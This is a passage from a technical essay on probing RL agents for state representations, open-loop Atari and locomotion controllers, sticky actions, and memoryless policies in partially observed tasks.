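where H_V(S | φ) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve with the features, and H_V(S) is the lowest without them. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals R² times the variance of the target. In the two-feature example, usable information is zero for linear probes and one bit for small networks.

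Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, as it does when someone decrypts a message. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses this point to reply to Pimentel and colleagues, arguing that the goal of probing was never to estimate mutual information, because a representation is valuable for having already made a property accessible.

For an agent, the natural choice of V is whatever the later layers can compute. In the 2019 agents that is a single linear layer, so a linear probe is about as powerful as the agent's own policy layer, and a fairer test than it may seem. But the policy layer has to read out an action, not the ball's position. Earlier layers could work out "move up" from the ball's height and pass on little more than that result. The ball's position would then affect every move but still be hard to decode from the last layer.

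### What one pixel of error does to a score

The choice of metric can lower a score just as much. Suppose one feature equals the ball's horizontal position, a whole number from 0 to 159, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one pixel. If all positions are equally common, their variance is (160² − 1)/12, or about 2,133. The noise adds a variance of 1, so linear regression gives an R² of 2,133/2,134, or about 0.9995. But rounding the feature gives the exact pixel only when the noise is smaller than half a pixel, so its accuracy is about 38 per cent.

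The linear classifier is not to blame for the difference, although it may seem odd that weighted sums could separate 160 values that lie along one line. Give the value k a weight of k and a bias of −k²/2. For a feature x, its score is

kx − k²/2 = x²/2 − (x − k)²/2.

The term x²/2 is the same for every k, so the k nearest to x scores highest, and the boundary between k and k + 1 falls at k + ½. With one pixel of noise, a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) converts these scores into exactly the right probabilities, so no non-linear probe could do better. The whole loss comes from the noise and from a metric that penalizes a one-pixel miss as much as a hundred-pixel miss.

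More noise widens the gap between the two measures:

| Noise, standard deviation in pixels | Mean error in pixels | R² | Exact pixel correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.99999 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9995 | 38% |
| 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.991 | 9% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.955 | 4% |

The third row matches the PPO agent's F1 of 0.09 in Pong. A feature that tracks the ball to within about four pixels, less than the height of a Pong paddle, can score that low, but this does not show that the agent had such a feature. The 0.09 is an average that also covers the two players' game scores, for which near misses are a less plausible explanation, and the supervised encoder's 0.87 shows that far more exact features were possible. An R² for the same features would help settle whether the agent tracked the ball approximately, but no one has published one.

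A real probe also has to find good weights by training, and in this example the biases run down to about −12,640. Anand and colleagues trained their probes with a learning rate of 0.0003 and stopped early based on the loss on held-out frames, so their probes may have performed worse than the best linear ones.

### Other choices that move a score

Rare values affect F1 more than accuracy. If a variable is 0 in 95 per cent of frames and 1 in the rest, a probe that always answers 0 has an accuracy of 0.95, but its F1 is 0.97 for the value 0 and zero for the value 1, which averages to 0.49. Anand and colleagues drop variables that hardly vary, which would exclude such an extreme case. In their results for the random player's frames, switching from F1 to accuracy raises the majority-class baseline from 0.14 to 0.24 and the untrained encoder from 0.44 to 0.48, while the supervised encoder stays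 at 0.82. The gap between the majority-class baseline and the supervised encoder therefore shrinks, although the features are the same.

For continuous quantities, an error in physical units is easier to interpret. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports its probe errors in degrees and centimetres. Its probes predict the sine and cosine of an angle separately, presumably because 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart as numbers but nearly the same direction. The paper then divides each error by that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets, so 100 per cent means the probe did no better than the control.

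A probe can also score low because its input is too limited. It cannot recover the ball's velocity from single-frame features, however good the encoder is. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, uses probes that read the activations at one square of the board, at a three-by-three block of squares, or at all squares ("global" probes). If the network spreads a variable over several squares, the smallest probe could miss it even when the largest decodes it easily.

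A probe's score also depends on whose behaviour supplied the frames. The agent that encodes only d would get an R² of 0.5 on frames in which the paddle moved at random, but almost zero on frames from its own games. Rankings can be more robust than scores. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* switched its reward probe from a barely trained player's games to an expert's. The F1 scores changed, but their rank correlation with later performance was exactly the same.

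### When the probe does the work

The arguments so far favour stronger probes, but a strong probe may succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this in language models. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label from the same 45. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only memorise each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

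| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the meaningless one, though even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. With linear probes, the first layer of the language model ELMo had higher accuracy than the second (97.2 versus 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4).

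Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between learning the task and finding the information, on the grounds that the two are the same in information theory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more practical objection, questioning the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. The probing method it introduces reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

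The dispute matters less for weakly decodable agents, because control tasks guard against reading too much into a high score. A low score may mean that the probe was too weak, and here the advice of Pimentel and colleagues is clearly right. If a flexible probe with plenty of data can recover the ball from the raw pixels but not from the features, the encoder has either removed the information about the ball or made it very hard to decode. If the probe succeeds on both, that shows only that the encoder has preserved some of the information in the image.

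### Decodable and used

Suppose a linear probe predicts the ball's height from the features φ as p·φ. Adding a small multiple of p to the features raises the probe's estimate and changes the agent's action scores by a multiple of Wp. If Wp is zero, the action scores stay the same, so the probe can decode the ball's height from a direction that the policy does not use. The untrained encoder in Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case, because its features scored 0.68 even though it had never learned to play.

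An agent can also use a variable that a probe cannot decode, like the agent whose earlier layers turn the ball's height into "move up" and discard the height. A probe score is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention. Echchahed and Castro's survey describes two kinds of intervention, in which researchers disturb either patches of the image or individual features and measure how much the policy or the reward estimate changes. Disturbing the image requires no probe, so a poor choice of probe cannot affect the result.

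Evidence on whether more readable state is associated with better play is limited. Besides its inconclusive four-game comparison with AtariARI scores, *Light-weight probing* tested a probe that predicts an expert's next action on nine games. The probe's correlation with performance was 0.57 or 0.39, depending on how performance is averaged over the games, and both figures were weaker than for the paper's reward probe. Even the reward probe's correlation was significant in only three of the nine games when each was tested separately. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), the probe's target is the entire puzzle the agent has to solve, and higher probe accuracy is associated with faster learning. Probes may predict performance well only when their targets are what the task requires.

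### A test that could make a null result informative

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) reports a test close to the one that the Atari agents never had. Each task is a small machine with a few hidden states, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. At each step, a symbol moves the machine to its next state. The agent chooses the symbol half of the time, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state.

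Because the machine is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible success rate. In the odd-even task it is 0.75, because an agent that has kept track always wins when it controls the last symbol and wins half the time when it does not. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the optimum.

Allchin first trained the same kind of network with the true states as labels. It identified the state with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so if a reward-trained agent fails the probe, the architecture is not the reason. With a weak learning algorithm, both reward and probe accuracy stayed at chance. PPO did much better on a task that requires counting in threes. In one version of the task, it earned 0.96 of the optimal reward, and the linear probe beat the majority-class baseline by 0.34.

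Whether PPO's score of 0.34 is high depends on the comparison. It is 57 per cent of the score for the network trained on labels, which beat the majority class by about 0.60, but on random play. It is 94 per cent of the score for an agent that received the true state as an extra training target, which reached 0.36 on its own play. This second score is probably lower because a good agent keeps the machine in a few favourable states, which leaves the probe less room to improve on the majority class.

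Allchin also tested 103 machines in which no symbol merges two states. The agents failed the state probe on 86 of them, and most of these agents also earned little reward. Agents rarely earned high reward without readable state. This modestly supports the task-relevant claim, but the evidence comes from one small recurrent network in tasks where the best play depends on the hidden state.

A comparable test for Pong would start with a winning agent and probe every layer, first with a linear probe, then with small networks, then with large ones. It would run the same probes on raw pixels for comparison. The targets would include the ball's position and its distance from the paddle, and the test would report prediction error in pixels as well as F1.

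The test also needs positive controls. The probes should recover the ball's position from a supervised encoder. They should also detect it when the true position, with four pixels of noise, is added to one of the agent's features. If they miss this added signal, their failure on the unmodified features is only weak evidence that those features lack the ball's position.

As a last step, researchers can change the ball's position in the console's memory, let the game draw the next frames, and see whether the agent's action changes. For comparison, they can change something of similar size that should not affect the action.

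| Strongest probe on the last features | Agent's move after the ball moves | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| recovers the ball | changes | the agent responds to the ball, and its position survives to the last layer |
| recovers the ball | stays the same | the position is decodable but unused |
| fails | changes | earlier layers use the ball and pass on only a result, such as the move |
| fails | stays the same, and the agent keeps winning | the agent does not need the ball's position |

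Only an agent in the bottom row would refute the claim that any good Pong player must track the ball. The 2019 probe scores do not show which row the Pong agent belongs in.

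## Controllers that ignore their observations

Researchers can move the ball in Pong to test whether an agent depends on the ball's position. Some controllers perform well without any information about the current state. These *open-loop* controllers choose actions based only on how much time has passed, while *closed-loop* controllers also respond to what they observe. An open-loop controller receives no signal that the ball has moved or that its robot is tipping over. If it still performs well, competent control does not always require an up-to-date estimate of the environment's state.

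### From a recurrent network to a finite machine

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained six agents to play Atari games from images and found that two were open-loop controllers. All six are *recurrent* networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. At each step, an encoder turns the current frame into features fₜ, the network updates its memory to hₜ = δ(fₜ, hₜ₋₁), and the action depends on hₜ alone. The memory is 32 real numbers, which are hard to interpret directly, so Koul and colleagues converted each network into a machine with a small number of states.

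Their tool is a *quantized bottleneck*, a small network that compresses a vector x into a code, rounds every entry of the code to −1, 0 or 1, and then rebuilds the vector:

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))),

where E is the compressing part and D the rebuilding part. Before rounding, each entry passes through the function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). Its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so a whole range of inputs near zero gives an output near zero, and the code makes use of the middle value. An ordinary tanh is steep there and would rarely settle on it.

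Koul and colleagues train one bottleneck on the features and another on the memory, then insert both into the trained agent. All information going from the encoder to the memory, or from one step's memory to the next, then passes through a rounded code. If the score drops, they train the combined network further to match the original agent's action probabilities.

They then let the network play and list every memory code that occurs (the *states*) and every feature code (the *observation symbols*). A code with 64 entries has 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) possible values, but the Pong agent used only about 380. They record in a table which state follows each observed pair of state and symbol. The result is a *Moore machine*, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed action.

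Finally, *minimization* merges states that produce the same action and respond to every symbol in equivalent ways, and merges symbols that have the same effect in every state. The smaller machine plays exactly as the original did, and its structure shows how the policy uses memory. If each symbol leads to the same state regardless of the current one, the policy needs no memory. If only one symbol remains, the policy ignores its observations.

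Koul and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial tasks with known answers. In each task, the environment moves among four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the current mode. In Amnesia, every observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so an agent can succeed by counting steps. In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only when that mode begins, so the agent needs both observation and memory.

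The smallest correct machines for these tasks have 4 states and 4 symbols, 10 states and 1 symbol, and 10 states and 4 symbols. The procedure recovered them exactly in 11 of 12 runs. In the remaining run, on Tracker with the smallest bottlenecks, it produced 50 states instead of 10. On seven standard problems in which a network has to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s, it found the smallest machine for six with the larger of two bottlenecks. With the smaller one, it produced 115 states instead of 4 for checking that a string contains an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Whenever the procedure failed in these tests, it produced too many states.

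### Six Atari policies as small machines

The table gives the results for the six games. The ranges cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes, and minimization left every score unchanged.

| Game | Original score | Bottlenecks inserted | After further training | States, before → after minimization | Symbols, before → after minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 → 3–4 | 371–374 → 10–12 |
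| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 → 24–33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 → 13–14 | 1,167–2,605 → 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 → 8–11 | 1,514–1,874 → 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 → 6–12 | 1,457–1,921 → 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine wins 21–0 with three states, one for each action, and ten observation symbols. Each symbol leads to the same state whatever came before, so the policy simply assigns an action to each of ten classes of frame. A frame's class carries at most 3.3 bits of information, far too few to specify the positions of the ball and both paddles, let alone the score.

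The machine shows how few distinctions the final choice of move requires, but not how much the encoder's earlier layers represent. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) warn in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimization can merge states with different meanings and so obscure how a policy works. They prefer to start from the full machine and simplify it less.

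The absence of memory may also be partly due to the test conditions. Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games, in which the same actions always produce the same frames. Before minimization, the Pong machine has almost as many symbols as states. If the agent wins every point with much the same rally, each symbol identifies a single moment of that rally. Memory would then add no information, even if the original network used it. The unminimized machine's transition table has about 140,000 cells, of which a repeated rally would fill a few hundred, and minimization can merge any states that the recorded transitions do not distinguish.

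Bowling is a clearer case because its machine has only one observation symbol, so nothing on the screen can influence it. It runs through an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues note is not obvious from watching the agent play. The agent scores 60, far below the 300 of a perfect game of ten-pin bowling but above the 42.4 they list for DQN, an influential early Atari agent that estimates from the screen how much reward each action will bring.

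The bottleneck is an intervention that replaces every frame's features with the same code, and the score stays at 60 without further training. This shows that the agent did not need information about the pins to score 60, which a low probe score could not have established. The original encoder may still have kept a good deal of that information.

A probe might even succeed on the Bowling agent's memory. In a deterministic game with a fixed sequence of actions, the step number determines where the ball is, so a probe could predict the ball's position from the agent's step counter even though the agent receives no information about the ball. The probe could not recover everything, because the agent's loop repeats the same memory states at different points in the game. If someone moved the ball, the counter would continue as before and the prediction would be wrong. When an environment always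 unfolds the same way, high decodability therefore does not prove that the agent perceives it.

In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the machine has a single state and always presses Up, regardless of traffic. It scores 21, about a third less than DQN's 30.3, which makes it a weaker example of a competent controller.

The other three agents use both memory and observations. In Breakout, the converted agent lost a distinction that its policy needed, and it failed in the way the task-relevant claim predicts. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks. The bottlenecks reconstructed this rare situation poorly, so the converted agent never pressed the button and the game timed out. The agent's score fell from 773 to about 400.

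### The Brute and sticky actions

The Bowling agent learned a fixed sequence of actions through ordinary training, but an algorithm called the Brute is designed to search for such sequences. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe it in detail in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a critique of how researchers test agents on Atari games.

The Brute treats the history of a game so far as the current state. It stores the histories it has tried in a tree, where each node records what followed each action and how much reward it brought. It computes the best total reward available from every node by working backwards from the ends of the branches. It then replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once at a node is enough to know its result.

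This method ignores what the frames look like and cannot apply what worked in one situation to a similar one, but it was still competitive. An earlier study, using a different evaluation protocol, found that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

To expose controllers of this kind, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*. At each time step, the environment ignores the agent's choice a with probability ς and repeats the previous action:

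Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

They set ς to 0.25. The chance that the old action lasts exactly k extra steps is then ςᵏ(1 − ς), which gives an average delay of a third of a step. (The formula in the paper mistakenly swaps ς and 1 − ς.) A closed-loop agent can see that its paddle is a little late and adjust, but an agent replaying a memorised sequence cannot, so its timing errors accumulate. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the probability that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

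| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. Sticky actions reduced the Brute's score by 62 to 100 per cent in every game tested, while DQN's score never fell by more than 11 per cent. Milder forms of randomness would not have revealed this difference. One common method starts each game with a random number of idle steps, but the game is deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well.

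The Brute's score of 1.1 in Freeway is surprisingly low, because the agent that always presses Up scored 21. The set-ups may differ in detail, but the gap suggests that the Brute's search failed to find a good open-loop sequence, even though one exists. Searching through raw sequences takes a lot of computation when rewards are far apart. *Frog Soup* (2025), a study of the game Frogger, describes a similar search that needed at least 1,320 additional simulation steps and 23 minutes to raise the score to 9, and ran out of memory before it reached 10.

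The sticky-actions test also misses some open-loop policies. If an agent always presses Up, repeating its previous action changes nothing, so the Freeway policy would pass although it ignores the screen. The test detects dependence on exact timing, which usually but not always accompanies open-loop control. The Bowling policy relies on a timed loop and would probably score lower with sticky actions, but Koul and colleagues did not run that test.

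High scores in deterministic games remained controversial after sticky actions appeared. Irpan's *go explore* (2018) discusses an exploration algorithm of that name, which returned to promising situations by resetting the game or replaying memorised actions. Its reported scores came from games randomised only at the start, while the results it was compared with came from games that also had sticky actions.

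The Brute shows that an agent can achieve a high score without perceiving the state. However, it is a poor example of control without a model, because its tree explicitly records what follows from each action along every path it has tried. This record is useless once the game departs from those paths. The Brute needs only the final sequence of actions to play, and that sequence does not contain the record.

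### Walking to a fixed rhythm

Atari games without randomness are artificial, and one might expect physical control to be different. A walking robot has to keep its balance while its feet hit the ground and slip. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, nevertheless got five simulated robots to move with nothing but sine waves. The desired angle of joint i at time t is

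qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where aᵢ sets how far the joint swings, bᵢ is the angle it swings around, and φᵢ is a phase shift that determines whether it moves ahead of or behind the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, which lets a leg swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds. No term in the equation depends on the robot's state, so a computer could work out every desired angle before the robot takes its first step.

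The optimization algorithm CMA-ES chooses the constants. It tries a batch of 30 settings, measures the total reward each earns in an episode, and moves the next batch towards the better ones. Raffin and colleagues compared the results with those of several learning algorithms, including PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and encourages some randomness in its actions. Each had a million steps of training, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

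| Task | Fitted constants | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (three-link chain) | 3 | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Ant (four legs) | 25 | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, flat body) | 19 | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 7 | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 19 | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The second column follows from the number of joints in each robot and the constants that Raffin and colleagues allowed to vary. On average, PPO used 800 times as many parameters as the oscillators, and SAC 27,000 times as many. The oscillators beat PPO on three tasks and lost on two. However, PPO's entries for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including their margins of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

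The oscillators have the best score in Swimmer, but on the other four tasks they reach only 23 to 47 per cent of SAC's score. The Ant figure also overstates their performance, because the standard reward includes one point for every step on which the robot has not fallen. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still could earn most of the oscillators' score of 1,235. Raffin and colleagues toned down their description between versions. The first, *A Simple Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), sought the simplest baseline "capable of competing" with deep reinforcement learning, while the revision refers only to "a simple baseline".

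A controller that does not read its sensors is unaffected when they fail, but it is still vulnerable to unexpected pushes. SAC's performance deteriorated quickly when Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor or made it fail. When they trained SAC with that noise from the start, it learned to disregard the sensor and still did well, so the ordinary SAC agent had come to depend on an input that the task did not require. The oscillators' scores fell too when there was a 5 per cent chance at each step of a 5-newton push in a random direction, or about 50 pushes per episode, because their equation has no means of responding to a stumble.

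Raffin and colleagues also tried both methods on a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with springs in its eight joints. They optimized each controller in simulation for maximum forward speed and then ran it on the hardware ten times.

| Controller | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 |

On the physical robot, the oscillators kept about two thirds of their simulated speed, while SAC kept a twentieth. The oscillators' 0.36 metres per second was the fastest walk on record for this robot. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in simulation but not on physical motors. Raffin and colleagues deliberately made the comparison hard for SAC by leaving out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulated physics during training or penalizing jerky motion.

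### Where the loop closes

The oscillators produce desired angles, but the simulated robots need torques. A *PD controller* (for "proportional-derivative") converts one into the other at each joint:

torque = k_p (q_desired − q) − k_d q̇,

where q is the joint's actual angle and q̇ its actual speed. This is feedback. If something holds a leg back, q falls behind q_desired and the torque increases. The complete system is therefore not open-loop, and its constants k_p and k_d, which differ from task to task, do not appear in the parameter counts above.

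Raffin and colleagues count the PD controller as part of the environment because most real robots come with one. Another good argument for this choice is that the formula describes a damped spring, with stiffness k_p and friction k_d, that pulls the joint towards a moving target. A mechanic could build one out of metal, and few people would say that a spring observes the leg or has a model of it. The PD controller also receives only joint angles and speeds, not the robot's height, tilt or forward speed, which one would expect a walking robot to need for balance.

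Still, joint feedback probably makes the oscillators' task easier. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2017) compared agents that output torques with agents that output target angles and other high-level commands. They found that the local feedback built into the high-level commands can significantly affect learning, robustness and the quality of motion. In the standard versions of the five simulated tasks, an agent trained with PPO or SAC outputs torques directly, so it has to learn the feedback that the PD controller provides for the oscillators.

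A stricter experiment also removes joint feedback. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, optimized lists of actions, with one action per time step. On Ant and HalfCheetah, over episodes of 100 steps, these lists performed about as well as SAC, even though the starting position varied at random and only SAC could adjust to it. They also replayed SAC's actions from one episode blindly in another. Any loss in the replay comes only from the different starting position, so it shows how much of SAC's score depends on feedback.

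Whether open-loop control can work depends largely on whether small errors shrink or grow. Suppose a disturbance puts the robot a distance e away from its intended motion, and each step multiplies this error by a constant c, so that eₜ₊₁ = c·eₜ. If c is 0.9, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.12 after 20 steps without any correction. If c is 1.1, it grows to 6.7. A controller that measures the error can reduce c, but under open-loop control c is set by the robot's body and the ground. Eberhard and colleagues give two examples of tasks where a fixed sequence of actions generally fails, balancing an upright pendulum and playing Go, in which the right move depends on the opponent's.

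A walking robot can evidently leave a good deal of error uncorrected on flat ground, but less on a slope. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) tested a soft four-legged robot with suction cups on its feet. A learned closed-loop controller was 41 per cent faster than an open-loop gait on flat ground and 91 per cent faster on a 5-degree slope. Some of that advantage came from better movements in general. When the experimenters compared the learned controller with and without meaningful sensor signals, feedback accounted for a gain of 17 per cent on flat ground and 56 per cent on the slope. Speed also matters, at least in simulation. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) adds learned corrections to a fixed rhythm, and found that additional feedback from the joints improved tracking at higher commanded speeds.

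### Whether a fitted rhythm is a model

An open-loop controller that works is still fitted to its environment. In the simplest example, Raffin and colleagues published a short program that solves Swimmer by swinging two joints 0.62 times a second, with the second joint a twentieth of a cycle (about 0.08 seconds) behind the first. When they removed this lag and optimized the remaining constants again, the score fell from 356 to −82, which means the robot moved backwards. The lag therefore reflects something essential about how this body propels itself.

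The fitting process can involve a model even when the finished controller does not. Eberhard and colleagues improve their lists of actions by gradient ascent on the total reward J. The gradient for the action uₜ is

∇J = ∇ᵤr + Bₜλₜ₊₁, with λₜ = ∇ₓr + Aₜλₜ₊₁,

where r is the reward, and λ measures how much a small change in the state x would alter the reward still to come. The matrices A and B describe how the next state changes with the current state and with the action. The algorithm estimates them from trial runs in which it observes the full state. Together they form a model of the dynamics, although one that is valid only close to the current trajectory. After training, the algorithm can discard the matrices. For Ant, what remains is a list of 100 actions for eight joints, or 800 numbers.

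Whether those numbers, or the oscillators' constants, are themselves a model depends on the definition. They plausibly are on Ruffini's, since knowing that a lag of 0.08 seconds works well would help a little to describe the body that it works for. They are not on Thobani's, because the oscillators make no predictions about the body. Nor are they on Li and colleagues', because the oscillators receive no observations from which to compute a description of the world. The closest comparison is Thobani's golfer with the fixed putter. (Control theory has a further result, the internal model principle, about controllers that must be able to generate the signals they track or cancel, but here no outside signal sets the rhythm.)

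These definitions disagree because "the environment" includes both fixed properties, such as the length of a leg, and a state that changes from moment to moment. The optimizer adapts the oscillators to the fixed properties. The only quantity that changes in the oscillators is the phase θ. During an undisturbed walk, θ varies with the robot's posture, so a probe could probably predict the posture from θ, just as it could predict the ball in Bowling from the step counter. A push changes the posture without changing θ.

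The oscillators are therefore strong evidence against the full-state claim, most clearly in Swimmer, where they outscored every learning algorithm in the comparison. They are also evidence against the common assumption that a walking robot must track its own balance. The results are consistent with the task-relevant claim if "relevant" means whatever the task turns out to require. A clock is enough to walk at a moderate pace on flat ground without disturbances, but posture matters when there are pushes or slopes, and controllers that cannot observe it do worse. The many-goals claim does not apply, because the oscillators work only for the goal that the optimizer fitted them to.

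Engineers supplied the sine waves, but reinforcement learning can also produce rhythmic policies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents for producing easily compressible action sequences. They let each agent observe its surroundings for the first 15 actions and then generated the rest from the preceding actions alone. In running tasks with a simulated cheetah and a two-legged walker, even a rule based on an ordinary file-compression algorithm could continue the movement well enough to earn reward. In a swimming task with a fish, a learned sequence model did worse than random actions after 15 observed steps but better after 25.

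*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) reports a stronger case, in a recurrent network trained with PPO to control a cheap walking robot with slow, unreliable sensors. Although the reward was standard and the network had no built-in oscillator, its memory came to generate a walking rhythm by itself, much as spinal circuits in many vertebrates continue to produce a gait after the sensory nerves are cut. The network used motion sensor readings to adjust the gait for balance, but the basic rhythm did not depend on them.

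## Policies without memory in partially observed tasks

Unlike an open-loop controller, a *memoryless policy* responds to the current observation, but it keeps no record of earlier ones. In a partially observed task, several states can produce the same observation, and a memoryless policy must respond to all of them in the same way. Some memoryless policies perform nearly as well as the best possible policy, while others never finish the task. To count a memoryless policy's success as evidence against the claim that good controllers track hidden state, one must also know how much tracking would have improved performance.

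### Belief states

An agent with unlimited memory could compute its *belief state* b, which gives the probability b(s) of each state s, given everything it has observed and done. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule updates it to

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N,

where P gives the chance of moving from s to s′, O gives the chance of observing o in s′, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

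*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple test problem called RockSample, in which a simulated rover earns 10 points for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one. The rover can check a rock from a distance, but at the greatest distance its sensor is right only three quarters of the time. If a rock is good with probability 0.5, one "good" reading from that distance raises the probability to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.75²/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.9. Sampling the rock is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points on average.

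Once the agent has b, it can discard the readings. The past affects the future only through the present state, and b contains everything the past reveals about that state. Two histories with the same b therefore give the same probabilities for all later observations and rewards, whatever the agent does, so the same action is best after both. For this reason an optimal policy can always take the form of a function of the belief state, as van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) note in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of such tasks.)

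A belief state is always sufficient for optimal action, but an agent often needs much less. If the rover has no time for more checks, it only needs to know whether b is above 0.5. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small game in which the agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force usually pushes it down. A button switches the force off, and the agent can play optimally with one bit of memory that records whether the force is on.

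Planning with belief states also takes a lot of computation. Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016) point out in *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* that finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with storage that grows polynomially with the problem's size. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve it in general. Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, but such a policy takes little storage or computation to run.

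### Two states that look alike

A policy without memory can do arbitrarily worse than one with memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this with a task that has two actions and two states that look the same to the agent. Each action is correct in a different state. The correct action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

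An agent that can see the state earns R at every step. A memoryless agent that always chooses the same action is right at most once, then stays in the state where that action is wrong. A memoryless agent that chooses A or B with equal probability at each step earns zero on average. An agent that alternates between A and B does much better, because it makes at most one mistake.

The table gives the total payoff for R = 1 when each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

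| Policy | Total discounted payoff |
|---|---|
| sees the state | 10 |
| alternates A and B | 8 at worst |
| tosses a fair coin | 0 on average |
| always takes the same action | −8 at best |

All the figures grow in proportion to R, so the gaps between them have no upper limit. Singh and colleagues exclude the alternating policy from their search because it needs a memory of elapsed time. This memory is a single bit, which identifies the hidden state exactly from the second step onwards. The policy that comes closest to the full-state payoff therefore tracks the hidden state, although the two states produce identical observations.

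### A corridor with one reversed square

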